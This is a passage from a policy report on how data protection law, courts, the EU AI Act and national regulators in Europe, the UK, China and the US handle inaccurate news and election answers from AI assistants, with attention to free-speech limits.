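Data protection law applies more directly to the content of answers. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for its purposes. Under Article 16, people can demand that a company correct false data about them. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

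Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, including a politician. If an assistant wrongly reports that a minister has resigned, she can ask the company to correct the error without proving that it damaged her reputation or cost her money. This is more than she could get under the UK's Online Safety Act or the EU's Digital Services Act.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the rule with two complaints. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, presumed to be noyb's founder, Max Schrems, according to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*. OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him.

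The second complaint, made to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, was about ChatGPT telling a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his three children and tried to kill the third, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports. The story was invented, but it included correct details about his family and home town. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had started searching the web for people's names and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model.

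Neither complaint appears to have produced a published decision. *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the lead on the first, and that Poland's authority had been investigating a different complaint about ChatGPT since September 2023 without deciding it. Italy's data protection authority moved faster and fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly for processing people's data without a proper legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

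Correcting an error in a language model is difficult partly for technical reasons. A bank clerk can fix a customer's date of birth by changing one entry, but a language model has no separate entry for each fact. It consists of billions of numbers that together make some words more likely than others, and changing them to fix one fact can alter other answers. Retraining the model would be very expensive and might not remove the error.

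Companies therefore tend to filter the output, which can also do harm. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer when it was about to write the name Brian Hood. Hood was an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he was guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. The filter stopped the false claim but also stopped ChatGPT from telling voters anything else about an elected politician. A better fix is to have the assistant search for current pages whenever someone asks about a named person, though it can still misread those pages.

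The GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose of the data, so a company might also argue that its model is meant to produce plausible text, not facts. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, thought in 2024 that a model for inventing game storylines need not be as accurate as one people rely on for information. On that view, an assistant that searches the news and cites its sources should have to meet a high standard of accuracy.

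However, the GDPR covers only statements about people. ChatGPT's misleading figure on extreme weather events is not personal data, and neither is a wrong election date or an invented tax rule. The GDPR would not cover these errors even if the regulator were willing to act and the model were easy to correct.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has produced one of the clearest official tests of AI in elections. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, it compared the advice of four chatbots with that of two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The guides ask people for their views on a list of policies and show which parties share those views.

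Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56% of cases the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot the share was over 80%. D66, VVD, SP and PvdD barely appeared. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK were almost never recommended, even to voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly. If the test voters had been spread evenly over these ten parties, PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together should have come first in about 20% of cases.

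The AP blamed the chatbots' bias on the way they work and did not think it was deliberate (TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*). About one in ten Dutch people were likely to ask AI for election advice, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The chatbots hardly ever recommended D66, which won the most votes. Their advice evidently did not decide the election, though it may have changed some votes.

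The design suits a state body. The AP compared the chatbots with guides that voters already used, so it did not have to decide which party deserved anyone's vote, or even what each party stood for. In one of those guides, StemWijzer, the parties state their own positions. This separates the factual question of whether a party's programme fits a voter's stated views from the political question of whether the programme is any good.

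The AP is a data protection authority, but it ran the test because it also coordinates Dutch oversight of algorithms. The GDPR restricts what companies may do with voters' political opinions, which are sensitive personal data. The chatbots' fault, however, was in how they matched those opinions to parties, and a party's policy on housing is not personal data. As coordinator, the AP regularly reports on the risks of AI, and the government formally responded to one of these reports in August 2025 (Eerste Kamer, *Kabinetsreactie op de Rapportage AI & Algoritmerisico’s Nederland van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, 2025).

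The AP had the staff and independence to run the test, but no obvious power to make the companies fix the problems it found. It published a warning eight days before the election and fined no one. The warning was probably more useful to voters than a fine two years later would have been.

### German rulings on AI answers

Courts can order a company to stop making a particular false claim, and German courts have begun to do so. The fullest ruling comes from LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich. In January 2026, Google suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to searches for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Users who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that said the business was known for dubious practices, described its supposed subscription traps and advised them what to do. Google's AI had confused the publisher and a related company with other businesses, and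 none of the linked pages connected them.

The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at the email address they had used and referred the publishers to an online form. Eight days later a similar overview was still appearing. On 28 May the court barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

In Germany, an ordinary search engine is liable for other people's pages only once it knows of an obvious violation. The Munich court did not extend this protection to AI Overviews, because Google's AI generates new text and Google alone controls how it works. The court noted that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, and that Google could at least compare each overview with the pages it draws on. The victims also needed someone to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false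 claims.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared this with newspaper headlines, where a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. Google also told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to reflect information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google plans to appeal, according to Connor, a journalist at the German broadcaster DW.

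Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's claim that Google had misused its trademarks when AI Overviews recommended cheaper imitations of its brands. The court held that users see such an overview as a way of presenting search results, not as Google's own advertising. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reconciles the two rulings by noting that the Berlin overviews stayed close to the linked pages, whereas the one in Munich added claims and advice of its own.

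If higher courts accept this distinction, Google will have a good reason to keep its summaries faithful to their sources, which would make a considerable difference. The AI company Oumi found that AI Overviews answered 91% of test questions correctly, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers, The Decoder reports. However, a faithful summary of a false page might then be safer for Google than a correct answer that the linked page does not support.

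Vetrugno points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that other German courts have reached similar results under other laws. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok from claiming that Campact, a campaign group, was funded by taxpayers. The court could act against this political falsehood because it concerned a specific organisation. In the same month a Frankfurt court thought a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct doctors who compete with Google for readers' attention, but it dismissed the case because the overview, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false" (PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*).

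### Defamation cases in the United States

American courts have been more receptive to the argument that users should know chatbots can be wrong. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it produced a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its errors and the journalist quickly established that the claim was false. The judge also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

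This makes the Italian remedy look less harmless. A permanent warning under the chat window is meant to make users careful, but it may also help the company escape liability in an American court when users aren't careful.

More recent American cases have gone better for claimants. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a defamation claim by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false sexual assault accusations against him and offered arguments for his execution. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", according to Claims Journal (2026). She has not decided whether Google defamed him.

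The constitutional protection of speech requires a public figure like Starbuck to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is difficult when no employee wrote or read the statement. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes a "sensational" theory in Starbuck's lawsuit, in which the chatbot allegedly incriminated Google itself. But if the chatbot invents crimes, its output is weak evidence of what Google knew.

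A complaint that the company ignored is better evidence. James Keene, whose life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for three murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that false claims about him continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. A federal judge let part of his case proceed that month.

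Businesses may find it easier to show what an error cost them. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says customers cancelled contracts after Google falsely told them that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reported that the case was one of at least six American lawsuits over AI defamation in two years.

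### Errors that leave nobody to sue

Court cases have some advantages over regulation. Both sides present evidence, and a judge rules on one statement without having to set a general standard for political truth. No official chooses which errors to pursue. Courts can also act quickly when necessary. The Munich injunction came just over four months after the publishers first saw the overview. Because the order covers the claim, not just one wording of it, Google has to prevent the same falsehood from reappearing in different words.

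A court can act only if someone brings a claim. If an assistant gives 10,000 people the wrong polling date, it defames nobody, and a lost vote is hard to compensate. A false account of what a new law forbids has no obvious victim. In England, a person defamed by an answer must also show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one user saw it.

Lawsuits may also push companies to fix the wrong errors. If a false claim about a wealthy businessman could cost millions and one about postal voting costs nothing, a company that wants to limit its losses will check claims about named people first. The cheapest precaution is often to say less about people who might sue, including some who hold public office.

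German consumer law suggests a partial answer, because the association that sued Dr Rick and Dr Nick did not need to find a patient they had misled. Parliaments could give electoral authorities or approved associations a similar right to seek a court order against false information about how to vote. The facts would be easy to prove, and the judge would not have to take a political side. The authority or association would still have to discover the error before polling day.

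## What AI-specific laws and bodies can do about news accuracy

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a duty of accuracy in Article 15, but the duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. General assistants such as ChatGPT are not normally in that class, so the duty does not usually cover their errors about news, including those that leave nobody to sue. Most of what the Act requires of ChatGPT concerns labels, documentation and the dangers of very capable models.

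### Who has to be accurate under the AI Act

A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it while in use. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must state in the instructions how accurate it is and by what measure. If these rules applied to assistants, OpenAI would have to publish an error rate, which is more than the CMA now requires of Google.

Assistants come closest to falling under the duty through the Act's election category, which lists as high-risk any system intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Whether a system is covered depends on the purpose its provider gives in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A party's chatbot for winning over undecided voters would qualify. ChatGPT probably wouldn't, even if it gave people the wrong polling date and many of them missed the vote, because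 OpenAI does not offer it as a tool for influencing votes. A company can strengthen this defence by banning political campaigning in its terms of use.

Voting advice is a harder case. The chatbots in the Dutch data protection authority's test steered most voters towards two parties, but their owners had not built them to do this. If one of those companies added a carefully tested election guide to its assistant, the guide might well be high-risk and have to meet Article 15. A competitor whose assistant gave worse advice without a dedicated election feature might have no such duty. Intended purpose is a sensible test for a program that only sorts CVs, but it works badly for a product that people use for many different tasks.

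Even the makers of high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for election systems and most other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. France will elect a president in April 2027, before the accuracy duty applies to campaign chatbots. A system already on the market by December 2027 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. AI companies change their models too often to benefit from this exemption for long, though they may dispute which changes are significant.

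Article 50, on transparency, does apply to general assistants. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images and sound so that software can recognise them. Services already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An answer to one user probably doesn't count as "published". These rules could help people trace machine-written news, but the marks don't show whether a quotation is real or invented.

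### Systemic risk in models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the language models that assistants run on. Every developer must document its model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

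The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses "systemic risk" more broadly, to include harm to elections or public debate from the way a large service works. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. The ability to persuade many people to abandon their political opinions fits that definition, but naming the wrong pope hardly does, because the mistake shows a lack of capability and is probably more common in smaller models below the threshold.

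The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, shows developers how to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The last is the closest to news accuracy, but it means distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception, so it does not cover ordinary mistakes.

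The code also tells companies to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to democratic processes and risks from false content. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI whether it had considered recurring false answers about voting and, if it had dismissed them, why. This is a weak basis for enforcement, since the company first judges which risks to consider and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

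Evaluating a model without its search tool can also miss errors caused by search results. Copilot's error about the Oxford vaccine trial came from an old BBC page that its search had found. The same model might have answered correctly with a better page.

### The AI Office after the Omnibus

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

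According to Digital Policy Alert, the Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of many finished products under the AI Act from the same day. The office now supervises systems made by the same company or group as the model inside them, and any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large platform or search engine designated under the DSA. National authorities still supervise other systems.

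| Assistant | Same group makes the model | Designated under the DSA, or part of a designated service | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | AI Office |
| Google's AI Overviews | Yes | Yes | AI Office |
| Gemini app | Yes | No | AI Office |
| Copilot inside Bing, using an OpenAI model | No | Yes | AI Office |
| Copilot outside Bing, using an OpenAI model | No | No | National authority |
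| Perplexity, using another company's model | No | No | National authority |

This closes one gap, because the Gemini app falls outside both the CMA's attribution rule and, so far, the DSA's strictest duties. But it leaves national authorities with little say over the most popular assistants. The German states want their media authorities to supervise media under the AI Act, but that role would not let them act against ChatGPT. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is longer than many election campaigns.

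The AI Office's powers would be well suited to investigating accuracy. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and require access to its systems. They can also order the company to keep data, which could include past answers, and charge it for an investigation that finds a breach.

The AI Office has these powers to enforce the AI Act, but nothing in the Act requires ChatGPT's answers about the news to be right, so the Office has no breach to investigate. For AI within the largest platforms and search engines, the Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry", which leaves accuracy mostly to the DSA. The AI Office and the DSA enforcement team also cannot freely share evidence. If AI Office inspectors came across OpenAI's error rates while checking its labels, their DSA colleagues would have to request the figures separately unless OpenAI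 agreed to their use in a DSA case.

A different part of the Omnibus offers a better model for an accuracy duty. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. If a provider did not intend its system for this, the ban applies only where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could apply the same test to voting information. A company would be in breach if it had done little to prevent an error that testers could reproduce, but not for a single wrong date. "Reproducible" would have to mean that the error recurs at a certain rate over many attempts. The penalty should be milder than a ban from the market.

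### The UK's missing regulator

Britain has no AI Act or AI regulator. At least 13 regulators deal with AI as part of other work, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A government witness argued in evidence published by UK Parliament that existing laws apply in the same way whatever the technology. A false statement about news that is lawful on a website is therefore usually lawful from an AI assistant too.

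Three of those regulators appeared before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). The chair asked Andrew Breeze, who directs Ofcom's policy on online safety technology, whether gaps between regulators left any harms uncovered. Breeze said that nothing immediately sprang to mind. But when the MP Peter Swallow later asked about misinformation, Breeze confirmed that lawful falsehoods were mostly outside Ofcom's powers and said he knew of no other UK organisation that regulated them.

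Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, another big business that can do enormous good or a lot of damage, and said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Breeze thought sector regulators could deal with AI's effects in their own fields if it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, but that it might need its own regulator if it is more like pharmaceuticals. He wanted any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, replied that AI is "not one thing" and that the government should first fund existing regulators properly. Her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012.

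None of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product, as Chakrabarti established, and prior approval is where the comparison with medicines works least well for news. A pill's trial results still apply a year later because its ingredients are the same, but an assistant has to answer questions about events that happened after any test. If a regulator had approved Gemini in March 2025, Francis would have been the right answer to a question about who was pope. By late May that answer would have been wrong, even if nobody had changed the model.

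Approval before release could still catch a new model that handles dates or quotations worse than the old one. But the way medicines are monitored after approval is more relevant. Doctors and patients report side effects, and the regulator looks for patterns. A news regulator could not rely on users to report errors this way, so it would have to run its own tests all year.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with Chakrabarti. Its report of 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. According to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the regulator would be independent, issue codes of practice, demand transparency and punish companies. High-risk systems would need approval in advance.

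The proposed law would have lighter rules for low-risk uses such as shopping and planning social events, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The same assistant can plan a party and explain an election, so the law would have to grade each use separately. The committee focused on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, so a duty of news accuracy would need a different basis, perhaps the right to free elections. Ministers could follow the committee's main recommendations without creating such a duty.

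Ministers have not said whether they will follow them. In July 2024 they promised legislation on the most powerful models, but they have not introduced a bill. They also missed the 14 November deadline for replying to the committee, as campaigners complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government has struggled to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which does not commit the government to any particular law.

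For now, the government's main source of technical expertise is the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and has more than a hundred technical experts. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies let it examine their models voluntarily, and it has no statutory power to demand a model or make a company fix one. When ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It has still produced some of the best evidence on whether chatbots misinform voters, so a body of this kind can do useful research on news.

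### China's combined regulator

China makes one authority responsible for both the accuracy and the politics of AI answers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also runs much of the country's internet censorship, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. It also requires companies to take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable. This replaced a requirement in an earlier draft that generated content be true and accurate, which no company could have guaranteed.

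A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. In practice, companies need the administration's acceptance before they offer a chatbot to the public. The administration had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. As a method, this is better than anything European regulators now require, since a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

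The standard's list of risks starts with political content, including damage to the country's image. Plain inaccuracy comes at the end, as a concern for sensitive services such as medical information. The Chinese company DeepSeek's app has refused to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. An accurate answer about the killings could get the company into trouble with the authority that is supposed to make its answers more reliable.

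Other countries could adopt the two-way refusal test without copying the institution. The authority that measures accuracy should have no power to decide which political subjects a chatbot may discuss, or to keep a service off the market until the authority approves its answers. Otherwise, companies would have a strong reason to withhold accurate answers that might offend the government.

### Whether a specialist body should take charge

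Finding the cause of a recurring error is harder than measuring how often it happens. A specialist AI body would have an advantage in finding causes if the law gave it access to unreleased models, search settings and samples of past answers. It could tell whether a wrong date came from the model or from a bad web page, and test a new model before millions of people used it. It could also require a developer to fix a fault once, in the model, for all the products built on it. Ofcom has no power over this "upstream layer", as Breeze told the human rights committee, and he found the AI Security Institute's help useful for that reason.

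The institute has less of an advantage over Ofcom in technical staff than it seems to. Breeze said that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The institute's staff is similar in size but has more experience of testing the most advanced models.

Much of the work would be editorial rather than technical. Suppose a regulator marked 500 answers from each of five assistants, and each answer took three hours to check. One round would take 7,500 hours, or four to five people working full-time for a year. Covering all 24 official EU languages would take about 110 people, roughly as many as the institute's whole technical staff. The checkers would need to know each country's politics and notice when an answer is misleading even though its figures match the source. A specialist body could make up for its lack of news judgement by hiring journalists.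 It would still have to work out what counts as a significant error, which Ofcom has been doing for two decades.

Its priorities would be much harder to change. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement that humans must stay in control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His main concern was AI that could improve itself without human direction. He also said that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British AI safety, including access to models, incident reporting and the power to stop a release, but the accuracy of news was not among them. In the United States, the 2026 proposals in Congress for a frontier AI regulator also focus on dangerous capabilities.

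If a specialist body's hundred experts can't deal with both an attack on the benefits system and a chatbot that misreports a strike, they should deal with the attack. Parliament could give news accuracy its own unit and budget within the body, but managers would be tempted to move the unit's best staff whenever a more dangerous problem arose, and they would often be right to do so. A safer option would be to give the body a supporting role, with a legal duty to examine a model when the regulator responsible for news accuracy asks.

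## Press freedom and the danger of an official judge of truth

To find an AI answer about public affairs inaccurate, any regulator must decide what is true, and governments have an interest in many of those decisions. An official who judges an answer about hospital waiting lists or a police shooting is judging an account of the state that employs them. No British official decides outside a courtroom whether the Guardian has reported such a story accurately.

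People who object to an accuracy regulator may fear any of three dangers. A government could use the regulator to control what assistants tell people. The government could also gain indirect control of the press through rules on which sources count as reliable, because a newspaper left off the list would lose readers without being banned. And companies could stop answering political questions to avoid trouble, even if nobody had asked them to. A safeguard against one danger can make another worse. For example, if assistants could repeat only approved sources, officials would no longer have to judge answers but would have more power over newspapers.

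The British proposal to promote "trusted" news already poses a danger to the press. Pinsent Masons' *UK looks to reshape public service media* quotes Gemma Erskine, a lawyer at the firm, on the "fine line between prioritising reliable news content and accidental censorship".

### What Article 10 allows

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities. It binds the UK and every EU country. Both companies and their users can rely on it, and the users' right to receive information would still apply even if a court held that a machine has no right to speak. A government that restricts this freedom has to pass three tests.

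The restriction must be based on a law clear enough for people to foresee what it requires. A duty to test whether an assistant gives the right polling date would easily meet this standard, but a ban on "misleading accounts of public affairs" might not, because a company could not tell which accounts the regulator would consider misleading.

A restriction on speech must also serve one of the aims that Article 10 lists, such as public safety or protecting the rights of others. The list does not include truth, so a government would probably rely on the rights of others, including voters' right to free elections.

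Finally, the restriction must be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing need and goes no further than that need justifies. The European Court of Human Rights applies this test most strictly to restrictions on political speech. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer had handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper that reported the death of the president, who was standing for re-election. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. The European court found a breach of Article 10 and said that the article does not forbid people to pass on information, even if they strongly suspect it is untrue.

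States have slightly more room to act against falsehoods during elections. Polish courts can rule within 24 hours on false statements in campaign material. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), the Strasbourg court accepted that a fast procedure could help keep elections fair, but still found a breach because the Polish judges had been too quick to treat a local candidate's criticisms as lies. A fast remedy for wrong voting information could therefore be lawful if it did not extend to opinions about candidates.

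Broadcasting is a special case because Article 10 expressly allows states to license broadcasters, and the court gives governments some latitude, known as a margin of appreciation, in how they secure balanced news. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), it accepted that Moldova could revoke the licence of a television channel that had repeatedly broken rules on balance. The court took into account that the regulator had tried lighter penalties first and that the channel could go to court. In 2020, Britain's High Court also upheld Ofcom's findings against RT.

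Governments would surely argue that AI assistants deserve the same treatment as broadcasters, since a few companies reach huge audiences. But assistants use no scarce frequencies, and users choose what to ask. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on whether the comparison holds. It would probably accept a duty to test assistants and fix recurring errors, because such a duty punishes nobody for a single sentence, but it would probably reject a power to make ChatGPT change its account of a war.

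### False speech and AI output in American law

American law would restrict an accuracy regulator much more tightly. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Congress had made such lies a crime, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

Only four of the justices would have applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to any rule against falsehood as such. Two others applied a milder test and thought a narrower law might be acceptable, so ICLE, a law and economics research centre, goes slightly too far in concluding that any such rule would face strict scrutiny. Congress passed a narrower law the next year, covering lies about medals told for gain. Even the three dissenters, who would have upheld the original law, thought it "perilous to permit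 the state to be the arbiter of truth" on history and other matters of public concern, which are the matters an accuracy regulator would rule on.

The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of falsehood, including fraud, perjury and defamation. In 2018 the Supreme Court also remarked that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. If an AI assistant gives the wrong polling date by mistake, the error is not intended to mislead, so even this exception might not cover it.

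Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output (Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). The case later settled, so no higher court has reviewed her ruling.

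Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI output is protected by both the public's right to receive information and a company's right to editorial control. The second argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show as protected expression. ICLE adds a 2014 case in which a New York court dismissed a claim that the Chinese search engine Baidu had hidden pro-democracy material. The court reasoned that Baidu's selection of results was an editorial judgement.

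The term "editorial control" fits how a company trains its model to handle abortion or gun laws, but nobody at Google chose to name the wrong pope. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection might weaken when an AI tool makes decisions that no person has made. The right to receive information is the stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on who or what produced the answer.

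Treating an AI answer as the company's own speech can also have opposite effects in different countries. In Germany, it makes Google easier to sue over AI Overviews, which the Munich court treated as Google's own words. In the United States, the more an answer counts as the company's own speech, the harder it is for an agency to regulate.

Courts would also treat a federal accuracy standard with great suspicion, because an agency could not apply it without examining what the assistant said. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) imagine the same standard applied to newspapers. Few Americans would accept it as consumer protection if an agency announced that readers expect the truth and that a paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer.

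These three groups do see room for disclosure rules, because the government can sometimes require companies to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. They suggest that this could include system prompts, the standing instructions companies give their models. They think accuracy benchmarks are still too unreliable to be compulsory. That is a fair objection to general tests of political knowledge, but a test of whether an assistant knows when the polls close is much less open to dispute. It might be the only accuracy measure that an American court would let a government require.

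### Officials who have already put pressure on AI companies

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta objecting to chatbot answers to the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst ..." ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Donald Trump last, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey called this a "straightforward historical question" and cited the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem as evidence that the answers were wrong. Microsoft got a letter even though the announcement does not list Copilot among the chatbots that ranked Trump last.

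Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, arguing that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral. He demanded all the companies' internal records on how they select or censor inputs, and an explanation of why the chatbots appeared to deliberately rank Trump low. He also suggested in his letters that the companies could lose a federal protection from liability.

A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so no test could show that it was inaccurate. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes two law professors who thought the companies would win in court. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to suppress speech they couldn't ban directly. But Evelyn Douek of Stanford pointed out that legal protection does little if companies would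 rather appease an official than fight one. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not reply when Platformer asked about the letters. Bailey left office in September 2025, and no lawsuit over the rankings appears to have followed.

The White House has acted through federal contracts and through the FTC. Its order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order cites a real error, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But it also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that models should avoid, and lists no conservative equivalent.

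The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and the order advises caution about regulating private models. The guidance that followed in December read more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Still, a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may change it for both to keep the contract.

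A second order, issued that December, directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". The main target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. According to the order, the law embedded ideological bias in models. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit over the law in April 2026 (PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*), and Colorado replaced the law in May.

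The FTC's proposal came out on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. It would treat a company as deceiving consumers if it secretly steered its model's answers towards ideological aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors caused by the technology's limits would generally not count as deception. The policy on the "suppression of accuracy" would therefore exempt almost every mistake in the EBU study, but a company that made its model more cautious about race might have to defend itself.

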